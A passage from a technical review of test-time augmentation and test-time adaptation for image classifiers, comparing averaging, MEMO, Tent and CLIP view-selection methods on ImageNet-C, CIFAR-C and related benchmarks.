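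*An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, a 2026 study, tested models that predict the outcome of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer from scans, radiation doses, organ outlines and clinical records. Dropout and ensembles gave consistently useful uncertainty estimates, but estimates from augmentation varied widely, and augmentation significantly worsened predictions of swallowing problems. The study attributes this to the difficulty of choosing transformations that make sense for all the inputs together.

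## Plain averaging on corrupted images

Noise, blur and bad weather lower a classifier's accuracy. Averaging predictions over transformed copies of an image restores some of that accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images, but on ImageNet-C, averaging over ordinary crops and flips makes predictions worse, even for networks that gain from it on clean photographs.

### The benchmarks and their error score

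Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by damaging the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

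Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, but they can use four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same kinds of damage to the CIFAR test images.

The corruption error for corruption *c* compares a network's error rates E with those of AlexNet, the 2012 network, over the five severities *s*. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages the 15 results:

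$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

Here is an example for fog, with invented error rates:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 35% | 42% | 52% | 60% | 71% | 260% |
| AlexNet | 65% | 75% | 83% | 87% | 90% | 400% |

The corruption error is 260/400 = 0.65, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, corruption errors ranged from 0.57 (brightness) to 0.89 (frosted glass), and the mean corruption error (mCE) was 0.767. This means that the network made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassified 77% of the images.

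A low mCE may largely reflect better accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the increase in each network's error from clean to corrupted images, ResNet-50 scored 1.05, slightly worse than AlexNet.

### Crops and flips compared with learned policies

Molchanov and colleagues tested random crops and flips on ImageNet-C, along with the policies that their greedy search had chosen on clean images. These are the mean corruption errors:

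| Copies | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B2 | EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre crop, one pass | 0.687 | 0.655 | 0.559 |
| Crops and flips, 5 | 0.723 | 0.680 | 0.609 |
| Crops and flips, 10 | 0.708 | 0.665 | 0.594 |
| Crops and flips, 20 | 0.701 | 0.658 | 0.586 |
| Learned policy, 5 | 0.699 | 0.646 | 0.548 |
| Learned policy, 10 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.544 |
| Learned policy, 20 | 0.673 | 0.638 | 0.538 |

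On corrupted images, averaging predictions over cropped and flipped copies increased the error of all three networks at every number of copies tested. On clean photographs, averaging over 20 copies improved the networks' accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

Adding copies reduces the damage but may not remove it. For each network, the error with M copies is very close to a constant plus 0.15/M. If that pattern continued, unlimited copies would reduce the error to 0.693 for ResNet-50, 0.579 for B5 and 0.650 for B2. ResNet-50 and B5 would still do worse than with one pass, while B2 would do slightly better.

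The learned policies lowered the error by 2% to 4% with 20 copies. With only five copies, ResNet-50 still did worse than with a single pass.

Every form of averaging helped on the CIFAR benchmarks. The next table gives error rates in percent, averaged over corruptions and severities but not divided by AlexNet's error rates. "Tuned strength" means randomly drawn RandAugment transformations whose overall strength the team tuned on clean images.

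| Copies | PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10-C | VGG, CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet, CIFAR-10-C | PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100-C | VGG, CIFAR-100-C | WideResNet, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 10.93 | 11.65 | 7.96 | 35.31 | 36.80 | 30.79 |
| Crops and flips, 5 | 10.22 | 10.56 | 7.36 | 34.00 | 34.02 | 29.29 |
| Crops and flips, 10 | 10.06 | 10.31 | 7.23 | 33.74 | 33.51 | 29.07 |
| Crops and flips, 100 | 9.92 | 10.07 | 7.11 | 33.54 | 32.97 | 28.86 |
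| Tuned strength, 5 | 10.16 | 10.46 | 7.34 | 33.95 | 34.73 | 29.59 |
| Tuned strength, 10 | 9.97 | 10.19 | 7.20 | 33.60 | 32.71 | 28.06 |
| Tuned strength, 100 | 9.82 | 9.96 | 7.08 | 33.29 | 30.88 | 26.42 |
| Learned policy, 5 | 10.12 | 10.34 | 7.10 | 33.60 | 33.12 | 29.31 |
| Learned policy, 10 | 9.59 | 10.01 | 6.95 | 32.41 | 32.14 | 28.23 |
| Learned policy, 100 | 9.44 | 9.72 | 6.72 | 31.88 | 30.85 | 26.65 |

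The learned policies usually did best, but for WideResNet on CIFAR-100-C, tuning a single augmentation strength worked slightly better with 10 or 100 copies. Molchanov and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that extreme changes to already damaged images help more than conservative crops and flips.

### Which corruptions improve

A later experiment by Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) found the same split between the two benchmarks. *MEMO* mainly presents a way to adapt the network to each image, which the next section covers, but it also reports plain averaging as a baseline. They made their copies with AugMix, which puts an image through several random chains of transformations (such as rotation, shearing, shifting and posterising) and blends the results into one picture.

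| Network | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R, error | ImageNet-A, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.767 → 0.779 | 63.9% → 61.3% | 100.0% → 98.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.536 → 0.552 | 53.2% → 51.0% | 96.1% → 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained with MoEx and CutMix | 0.748 → 0.757 | 64.5% → 62.7% | 91.9% → 89.5% |
| Robust vision transformer | 0.494 → 0.530 | 52.3% → 49.0% | 73.9% → 68.9% |

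Averaging hurt all four networks on ImageNet-C, especially the most robust one. It helped all four on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The standard ResNet-50 gets every ImageNet-A image wrong, so averaging could not lower its accuracy there.

On CIFAR-10-C, averaging lowered a ResNet-26's error from 22.5% to 19.9%, but the effect depended on the corruption. These are the changes in percentage points, where a minus sign means fewer errors:

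| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −5.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Shot noise | −3.7 | −6.1 | −5.2 |
| Impulse noise | −4.0 | −6.1 | −7.4 |
| Defocus blur | −1.9 | −0.2 | **+4.2** |
| Frosted glass | −3.8 | −4.4 | −3.0 |
| Motion blur | −1.0 | **+0.7** | **+1.8** |
| Zoom blur | −0.3 | **+0.1** | **+2.2** |
| Snow | −2.9 | −3.7 | −2.7 |
| Frost | −2.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
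| Fog | −2.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| Brightness | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Contrast | −1.9 | −1.1 | **+3.2** |
| Elastic distortion | −1.7 | −1.3 | −3.9 |
| Pixelation | −2.8 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| JPEG compression | −3.9 | −5.5 | −6.6 |

All 15 corruptions improved at the lowest severity. At the highest, three kinds of blur and the contrast corruption got worse.

AugMix's blending may explain this. Blending shifted and rotated versions of an image mixes nearby pixels, which smooths out noise and JPEG artefacts but further blurs a picture already out of focus. It can also flatten contrast. The frosted-glass corruption fits this explanation less well, perhaps because it scrambles nearby pixels and leaves a noise-like texture. No experiment tested the blending separately, but Kalita and Singh also found that a blurred copy was the most informative on noisy images.

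### Why ImageNet-C gives the opposite result

The crops are a likely cause. ImageNet-C images are 224 × 224 centre crops, which cover about 77% of the usual 256 × 256 square. A random crop of a clean photograph can include parts of the scene that the centre crop leaves out, but every crop of an ImageNet-C image contains less of the scene than the single pass uses. A crop of 80% of the image covers 61% of the 256 × 256 square, and stretching it back to 224 pixels also enlarges the noise or blur by 12%. Molchanov and colleagues kept the crop settings they had chosen for full-size photographs and acknowledge that these may not be the best.

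The other benchmarks fit this explanation. The usual CIFAR crop shifts the image by a few pixels without enlarging it, and it helped on corrupted images. Averaging also helped on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which contain uncropped images. But those images also lack ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions, so either difference could explain the result.

The noise and blur that remain in every copy after a flip or crop can't explain why the error rises. They can make averaging less useful, but if every copy led to the same mistakes, the average would be as good as a single pass. Averaging reduced errors on CIFAR images even though their copies shared the same corruption.

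The stronger transformations in the learned policies may also bring some copies closer to the training images, for example by restoring contrast. The CIFAR results give this some support. Every learned transformation there ends with a random crop and flip, so comparing the policies with plain crops and flips isolates the effect of the extra changes. With 100 copies, these changed accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by at most 0.1 points but removed 3% to 6% of the errors on CIFAR-10-C. They therefore help specifically with damaged images, but we can't tell from the error rates whether they undo the damage or only make the network's mistakes more varied and so easier to average out.

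On ImageNet, the search could also choose how strongly each copy zooms in, so the learned policies may have beaten ordinary crops partly because they cropped less. A better test would corrupt full-size photographs before cropping them, and Molchanov and colleagues recommend building such a benchmark.

### Matching the transformation to the damage

If undoing damage helps, the transformation should depend on the image. Enomoto, Busto and Eda (2022), in *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions*, tested this on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of bird photographs. As a baseline, they replaced each CUB image with one copy altered at a random strength. A ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images fell from 48.4% to 41.8% with rotation, 37.9% with sharpening and 32.3% with brightness changes. Auto-contrast, which stretches the pixel values to fill the full range, raised it to 51.6%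 without lowering accuracy on clean images. Its effect depends on the image, since it changes washed-out images a lot and normal ones very little.

Their own method, DynTTA, trains a small network to look at an image and output a strength *m* and a weight *w* for each of K transformations *O*. It then blends the altered images into one:

$$\hat x = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, O_k(x, m_k)$$

This method blends transformed versions of the image and runs the frozen classifier once on the result, so it averages pixels rather than predictions. One of the transformations is URIE, a neural network that repairs images. The comparison below also includes the loss predictor of Kim, Kim and Kim, which picks the most promising of 12 transformations. All three methods were trained on the 15 standard corruptions and tested on the four extra ones. DeiT is a vision transformer.

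| Method | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, corrupted | DeiT, clean | DeiT, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 76.1% | 45.1% | 81.7% | 65.3% |
| Loss predictor | 76.1% | 46.0% | 81.1% | 64.2% |
| URIE alone | 74.6% | 49.1% | 81.0% | 67.5% |
| DynTTA | 75.9% | 50.6% | 81.3% | 67.9% |

Picking one transformation per image helped ResNet-50 slightly and hurt DeiT. DynTTA improved accuracy much more, but a substantial part of its gain came from learned image repair. On CUB, blending the loss predictor's 12 transformations raised accuracy on corrupted images from 48.4% to 52.5%. The full DynTTA method, which adds URIE and more filters, reached 58.0%.

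The test corruptions also resemble the training ones. Speckle noise, for instance, is close to Gaussian noise. When Enomoto and colleagues trained DynTTA on CUB without any of the benchmark's corruptions, the gain fell from 9.6 points to 3.4. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) similarly found that training augmentations help most against corruptions that look like them, and that robustness drops considerably on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

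DynTTA can run on about 7.2 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50 alone, so it needs far less computation than classifying ten copies of the image. For users who can retrain the classifier, training on AugMix images is a better option. It raised accuracy on corrupted CUB images from 48.4% to 60.0%, and adding DynTTA raised it only to 60.6%.

### Calibration on corrupted images

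The ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C comparisons of plain averaging report only errors, so its effect on calibration there is unknown. Conde and colleagues tested their learned weighting methods on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise and blur, after fitting every calibration method on clean images, where each brought the ECE down to 0.013 or less:

| Method | ECE, damaged | Brier score, damaged |
|---|---|---|
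| No calibration | 0.313 | 0.701 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.224 | 0.626 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.200 | 0.618 |
| V-ATTA | 0.205 | 0.602 |
| M-ATTA | 0.206 | 0.596 |

Isotonic regression, which learns a rising curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, had the lowest ECE with a single pass. The transformed copies gave slightly better Brier scores. But with every method, confidence and accuracy differed by at least 20 points on average, so none of these probabilities would be safe to rely on.

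Changing the calibration images may help more than adding copies. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) reports that calibrating on altered validation images instead of clean ones substantially improves calibration when the test images differ from the training images. This needs no extra passes at test time, and a user who averages over copies could also fit the temperature on altered images.

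Overconfidence also makes it harder to save computation. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes Selective-TTA, which makes augmented copies of an image only when the first prediction is uncertain. Noise can make a network confidently wrong, and Selective-TTA would then make no copies.

Results on artificially corrupted images may not predict how well averaging works on the damaged images a particular user will encounter. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that findings from ImageNet-C and its CIFAR counterparts do not always hold for more realistic changes. A user who expects poor images should therefore test averaging on labelled examples from the actual camera or scanner.

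## Adapting the model or selecting copies instead of plain averaging

Plain averaging keeps the network fixed and weights every copy equally. Test-time adaptation instead uses unlabelled test images to adjust the network, while selection discards unpromising copies before averaging. Either can help where plain averaging does harm, but the best choice depends on the shift, which is how the test images differ from the training images.

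### One gradient step per image

MEMO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, adjusts the network separately for each test image:

1. Make M copies of the image with AugMix and average the network's predictions for them.
2. Compute the entropy of that average.
3. Take one gradient step on all the network's weights to lower the entropy.
4. Classify the original image with the changed weights.
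5. Restore the old weights before the next image arrives.

With θ for the weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_\theta(y=k \mid t_m(x))$$

The loss is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it approaches zero only if the copies agree and the network is confident. Suppose a network with two classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on one copy and "dog" 0.99 on another. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, but their average is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy, 0.69. When Zhang and colleagues instead minimized the mean of the separate entropies, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 20.0% rather than 19.6%, a small difference.

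MEMO also adjusts the batch normalisation statistics, mixing the stored values with those of the test image at a ratio of 16 to 1. In the fog example from the first section, the stored mean is 4 and the foggy image's mean is 8, so the layer would subtract 4.24. These are the mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Robust vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
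| One pass, no change | 0.767 | 0.494 |
| Plain averaging | 0.779 | 0.530 |
| Statistics adjusted with one image | 0.714 | 0.480 |
| MEMO | 0.699 | 0.406 |

Adjusting the statistics, which requires no copies, accounted for 0.053 of MEMO's total improvement of 0.068 on ResNet-50. The gradient step improved the transformer much more.

The comparison with plain averaging is not quite fair, because the averaging baseline used the unadjusted statistics and only the altered copies. A fairer baseline would adjust the statistics and give the original image extra weight. The clearest evidence for the gradient step comes from a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs, for which the team did not adjust the statistics. Its error on ImageNet-A was 54.9% with one pass, 49.1% with plain averaging and 43.2% with MEMO. But for the robust transformer, plain averaging had a lower error than MEMO on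 the same images (68.9% against 69.8%).

With 64 copies on a ResNet-50, MEMO took 0.97 seconds per image and plain averaging took 0.77, mostly because the software made the copies one after another. With four copies, MEMO took 0.10 seconds and plain averaging took 0.06.

### Learning from a batch of test images

One foggy photograph reveals little about how fog changes the activations, because they also depend on what the photograph shows. Averaging over a few hundred foggy photographs largely removes the differences in content and leaves the effect of the fog. Batch methods therefore recompute the batch normalisation statistics from many test images at once. Zhang and colleagues gave the statistics from 256 test images the same weight as the stored ones, which would move the mean in the fog example from 4 to 6.

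*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adds a gradient step. For each batch, it replaces the stored statistics with the batch's own, then lowers the average entropy of the predictions by adjusting only the scale and shift in each normalisation layer. These make up less than 1% of the weights. By default, the step affects the next batch rather than the current one, and the changes accumulate as more images arrive.

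A network can trivially minimize the entropy of a single prediction by giving the leading class a probability of 1. This is harder with a batch because all its images share the same scales and shifts, so a change that makes the network more confident about one image also alters its predictions for the others.

On the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of that gain came from recomputing the statistics, which alone cut the error to 17.3%. On ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with recomputed statistics and 44.0% with Tent, compared with 47.4% for the best robust training method that Wang and colleagues cite.

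Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with MEMO. ImageNet-C scores are mean corruption errors and the others are error rates:

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | Transformer, ImageNet-C | Transformer, ImageNet-R | Transformer, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.767 | 63.9% | 0.494 | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| MEMO | 0.699 | 58.8% | 0.406 | 43.8% | 69.8% |
| Statistics from 256 images | 0.616 | 59.7% | 0.443 | 51.0% | 78.3% |
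| Tent, without resets | 0.544 | 57.7% | 0.468 | 50.7% | 82.1% |

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, adapting to a batch of test images gave much better results than adapting to 64 copies of one image. Each test run contained a single kind of corruption at a single severity, which is ideal for a method that relies on what the images have in common. The photographs in ImageNet-A have no common corruption, and both batch methods made the transformer less accurate on them. Tent raised its error by more than eight points.

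Tent also fails when the network starts out mostly wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the house numbers in SVHN, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. Entropy contains no information about the right answer, so lowering it can make a wrong answer more certain. Some later methods adapt on only some of the images. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which skips images above an entropy threshold.

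Most transformers have no stored statistics to replace, because they use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation afresh from each input. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) applied Tent to transformers on five real-world shifts, in data ranging from bird calls to tissue slides. Tent changed the results by less than half a point on all five, even though the team chose the best settings using the test labels.

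### Selecting copies for CLIP

Much recent work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares the embeddings. With v for the image's embedding, w_k for the embedding of class k's phrase and γ for a fixed temperature,

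$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, w_k)/\gamma)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(\cos(v, w_j)/\gamma)}$$

If the cosine similarity is 0.26 for dog and 0.25 for cat, and γ is 0.01, the logits are 26 and 25, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. CLIP doesn't need labelled training images for any class, so people often use it on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, is a 2022 method that adapts MEMO to CLIP. Its copies, which this literature calls views, go through four stages:

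1. **Augment.** Make 63 random copies and add the original.
2. **Score.** Compute the entropy of CLIP's prediction for each of the 64.
3. **Select.** Keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, which leaves six.
4. **Average.** Take the mean of the six predictions.

TPT then takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of this mean. The step changes only the embeddings of the four words "a photo of a", and both encoders stay frozen. CLIP classifies the original image with the adjusted embeddings, and TPT resets them before the next image.

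Selection matters because a severe crop may miss the object, and the filter assumes that CLIP will be unsure about such a copy.

Two methods from 2024 drop the gradient step. ZERO keeps the confident copies and lets each vote for its top class. MTA, which has no entropy cut-off, finds the point where the copies' image embeddings cluster most densely and compares that point with the class phrases, so a crop with an unusual embedding has little effect on the prediction.

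### What the gradient step adds

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured each stage of this pipeline on ImageNet-A by storing the embeddings of 64 copies per image and changing one stage at a time. Selection contributed 18.94 percentage points and the choice of averaging rule 2.13. The gradient step contributed −0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from no update.

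They explain the last figure by working out how the step pushes on the logits. For class c on copy m, with M selected copies, the push is

$$-\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_{m,c}} = \frac{p_{m,c}}{M}\Big(\log \bar p_c - \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_{m,k}\log \bar p_k\Big)$$

In the cat-or-dog example, the mean over the three copies is 0.53 for cat, 0.42 for dog and 0.05 for fox. For the original photograph, the formula gives a push of +0.036 on cat, −0.001 on dog and −0.035 on fox. The step therefore favours the class that already has the highest average, so it rarely changes the average's prediction. If a copy gives one class a probability of 1, every push is zero, so selecting the most confident copies keeps those that contribute least to the step.

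The formula describes the push on the logits but not how far they move, because they all depend on the same adjustable words. In CLIP, the direction of the push matched the real change only 61.5% of the time, so the measured −0.03 is better evidence than the derivation.

This seems to contradict TPT's published gains. The explanation lies in where the final answer comes from. Sukumar and Thayasiyam took it from the average of the selected copies, whereas TPT takes it from the original image. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, tested both, along with a rule of their own that gives the original extra weight. The first group of accuracies covers ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, and the second covers ten specialised datasets such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images:

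| Source of the final answer | ImageNet group, no step | ImageNet group, after TPT's step | Specialised, no step | Specialised, after TPT's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image only | 59.12% | 62.37% | 63.67% | 64.84% |
| Mean of selected copies | 64.45% | 64.26% | 63.95% | 64.03% |
| Original with extra weight | 63.65% | 64.26% | 65.02% | 64.60% |

The adaptation step raised accuracy in the ImageNet group by 3.25 points when CLIP classified only the original image, but lowered it slightly when CLIP classified the selected copies. Apparently the step moves the prediction for the original toward the copies' consensus. Averaging the predictions for the selected copies uses that consensus directly and, in this group, gave higher accuracy without any training.

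In their audit, Sukumar and Thayasiyam also tried MEMO's step in 54 configurations, covering two groups of weights and nine learning rates, and it never improved the averaged prediction. But MEMO takes its answer from the original image rather than an average, so this result does not contradict the gains that Zhang and colleagues reported.

More steps bring TPT closer to the accuracy that averaging reaches without any. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the number of steps from 1 to 20 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but running time rose 15-fold, from 26 minutes to 6.7 hours. ZERO, which takes no steps, also scored 56.1% in the same benchmark. TPT's accuracy also varied with the learning rate, from 47.4% to 52.7% across the values tested.

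TPT also needs more memory. Jiang and colleagues found that it took 0.200 seconds per image and 6.6 gigabytes, while their weighting rule without a tuning step took 0.059 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes. An ordinary CLIP pass took 0.017 seconds, so running 64 copies in one batch took only about three and a half times as long as running one.

### How well entropy picks copies

Selection accounted for most of the improvement on ImageNet-A. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that in 49% to 73% of all errors, the averaged prediction was wrong although at least one of the 64 copies gave the right class. A better choice of copies could in principle correct these errors without a better model.

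For each image, the AUROC over its copies is the probability that a correct copy has lower entropy than an incorrect one. Across all images it was 0.788. On the errors that selection could have corrected, it was 0.503, no better than chance, and 0.501 with a second image encoder.

Looking only at images where the average was wrong might select the cases where confidence misleads, because the average would probably have been right if the confident copies had been. To check this, the team split the 64 copies into two random halves, used one half to decide whether an image belonged in the group, and computed the AUROC on the other. The result was almost the same as the uncontrolled AUROC of 0.504, so this selection effect does not explain the finding.

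Choosing copies by entropy still helped slightly on these images. It gave an accuracy of 20.15%, compared with 17.17% for choosing at random and 84.03% for choosing with the true labels, which is about 4.5% of the possible improvement over random choice. The 84.03% overstates what is achievable without labels, because a few of the 64 severe crops can be classified correctly by luck, and no method without labels could be expected to find them all.

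Entropy probably fails here because it measures how concentrated a prediction is but not which class it favours. "Cat" at 0.90 and "dog" at 0.90 have the same entropy if the remaining probabilities match. In a test with labelled data, a model given the class of each probability chose copies 8.60 points more accurately than one given the same probabilities sorted by size. Nobody has yet found a way to use most of that class information without labels.

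The size of each crop is an extra signal that is easy to use because the software already records it. Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked the copies of each image by confidence and by the area they covered, then selected copies using a weighted mix of the two ranks. Average accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 63.2% to 64.2%, with gains on 14 datasets, seven of them statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on the other dataset, a set of textures, and rose by only 0.3 points on ImageNet-A.

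The evidence does not yet show that crop area accounts for all of this gain. The team used labelled images from each dataset to tune the weight and the number of copies kept, but left the entropy baseline at its standard setting. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from keeping a better number of copies. On the errors that selection could correct, crop area had an AUROC of only 0.510. They describe their method for predicting which datasets will benefit as label-free, but it requires knowing which copies are correct. Two explanations for why crop area helps failed when the team tested them.

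Jiang and colleagues address a related weakness of selection, which is that the original image may not survive the cut or may count for only one of six votes. Their rule blends the original's prediction p₀ with the mean p̂ of the selected altered copies:

$$q = \beta\, p_0 + (1-\beta)\,\hat p, \qquad \beta = 0.5 + 0.4\,(\delta - 0.5)$$

Here δ is the share of altered copies for which CLIP's prediction has higher entropy, and so is less certain, than for the original. β stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and is 0.62 when δ is 0.8. On satellite images, CLIP's accuracy was 42.1% with one pass, 37.2% with ZERO and 44.4% with this rule. On ImageNet-A, where close crops help a lot, ZERO was slightly more accurate (59.8% against 59.2%). Unlike the similar blend in V-ATTA, this one can change the predicted class and needs no labelled images.

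### Matching the method to the shift

Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 methods in one codebase using the same CLIP model (ViT-B/16). Besides those already described, the table includes TDA, which stores confident test images in a memory and compares new images with them, and BATCLIP, which adapts the normalisation layers of both encoders on batches of 64 images. The natural shifts are ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, a set of sketches and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The ImageNet-C figures cover only the highest severity, and the last two columns split them into the three noise corruptions and the other 12 corruptions.

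| Method | ImageNet | Natural shifts | Specialised datasets | ImageNet-C | Noise only | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one pass | 66.72% | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% | 13.6% | 28.5% |
| TPT | 68.85% | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| ZERO | 68.94% | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% | 4.0% | 27.7% |
| MTA | 69.02% | 60.77% | 64.86% | 25.42% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| TDA | 68.43% | 58.50% | 66.49% | 27.86% | 16.2% | 30.8% |
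| BATCLIP | 66.92% | 57.46% | 64.10% | 30.91% | 20.4% | 33.5% |

Selecting copies works well on ordinary photographs, sketches and artistic renditions. TPT, ZERO and MTA each gained more than two points of accuracy on ImageNet and between 2.7 and 3.7 on the natural shifts. They differ by less than 0.2 points on ImageNet, or about 85 images in 50,000, so their order there means little. ZERO and MTA are more sensible choices than TPT because they need no gradient step, and Jiang and colleagues' weighting is safer where crops might lose the evidence. The gains may be smaller on stronger models, since a better choice of copies could add more accuracy for CLIP's weaker ResNet-50 encoder than for ViT-B/16.

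Batch adaptation is the better choice for corrupted images. BATCLIP gained 5.4 points on ImageNet-C and almost nothing elsewhere. DeYO, which adapts only the normalisation layers and learns only from predictions that pass a reliability check, reached 34.98%, compared with 26.94% for Tent. Choosing carefully which images to learn from therefore mattered more than the number of weights adjusted.

With ZERO, accuracy fell from 13.6% to 4.0% on noise but rose from 17.1% to 23.5% on reduced contrast. Averages over all 15 corruptions hide how badly selection fails on noise. Kalita and Singh found on CIFAR-10-C that noise can make a classifier overconfident, so a rule that keeps the most confident copies may keep the worst ones, though the experiments did not test this explanation.

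Even the best of these methods misclassified about two thirds of the severely corrupted images. Batch adaptation can also greatly reduce accuracy on a different network. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, BATCLIP lowered ImageNet accuracy from 58.2% to 36.4% and ImageNet-C accuracy from 11.3% to 3.2%. A user should check batch adaptation on labelled images with the exact model they intend to run.

If damaged images arrive one at a time, or each has a different kind of damage, there is no suitable batch to learn from. MEMO is then the better-supported option for conventional classifiers. A network with batch normalisation gets much of the benefit from adjusting its normalisation statistics with the single image.

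For specialised categories, such as aircraft models or land types seen from a satellite, storing earlier test images helps more than making extra copies of the current one. TDA, which stores earlier images, gained 2.7 points on these datasets, compared with 1.2 for TPT, which uses copies. Stored images give CLIP information about the other aircraft in the collection, which it cannot get from 64 crops of one photograph of an unfamiliar aircraft.

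How much a memory helps depends heavily on how the system compares images. In *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation*, Tamim, Alim and colleagues (2026) kept the stored images fixed and changed only the encoder that found similar ones. On ImageNet-A, CLIP's own embeddings added at most 0.44 points, while embeddings from DINOv2-L, a separate network trained on images without captions, added 19.7. With a smaller DINOv2 model, a memory using one pass per image corrected 1,074 errors, against 878 for a 64-copy ensemble, with about a seventh of the computation. Much of this gain comes from running a second strong image model, so the comparison with averaging is not like for like.

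Methods that carry weight changes from one image to the next need a safeguard whatever the shift. When Huang and colleagues ran TPT on ImageNet-A without resetting it, accuracy fell from 50.6% on the first 500 images to 8.8% on the fifth 500 and about 3% by the end. Accuracy stayed near 60% throughout when they used the true labels to select only copies that CLIP classified correctly, but it collapsed again when they replaced half of those copies with misclassified ones. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar failure in early trials of MEMO without resets, where the network tended to give every image the same label with complete confidence. Users can't detect this failure by monitoring entropy, because these methods are designed to lower it. Those who adapt continuously therefore need periodic resets and some labelled images to check against.

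## Reformatting a prompt several ways as the language-model counterpart

A user can ask a language model the same question in several wordings or layouts and combine the answers, much as test-time augmentation combines predictions for several altered copies of a photograph. CLIP takes both images and text, so users can vary either one.

### CLIP's 80 templates

Instead of the single phrase "a photo of a dog", CLIP can use several phrases for each class. OpenAI published 80 templates for ImageNet, including "a sketch of a dog" and "a blurry photo of a dog". The user can average a class's similarity scores over all of them. With v for the image's embedding and w_{k,m} for the embedding of class k's phrase in template m, each of length one,

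$$\frac{1}{80}\sum_{m=1}^{80} v\cdot w_{k,m} \;=\; v\cdot\left(\frac{1}{80}\sum_{m=1}^{80} w_{k,m}\right)$$

The bracket does not depend on the image, so the user can compute it once and store one vector per class. Each new image then needs one pass, instead of the 64 needed to average over 64 copies of the image.

*Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on 11 datasets with CLIP's ViT-B/16. The last column shows MTA, the method from the previous section that looks for the densest cluster of image copies.

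| Dataset | One template | 80 templates | 64 image copies (MTA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Scenes | 62.3% | 65.1% | 65.0% |
| Satellite images | 42.2% | 47.7% | 38.7% |
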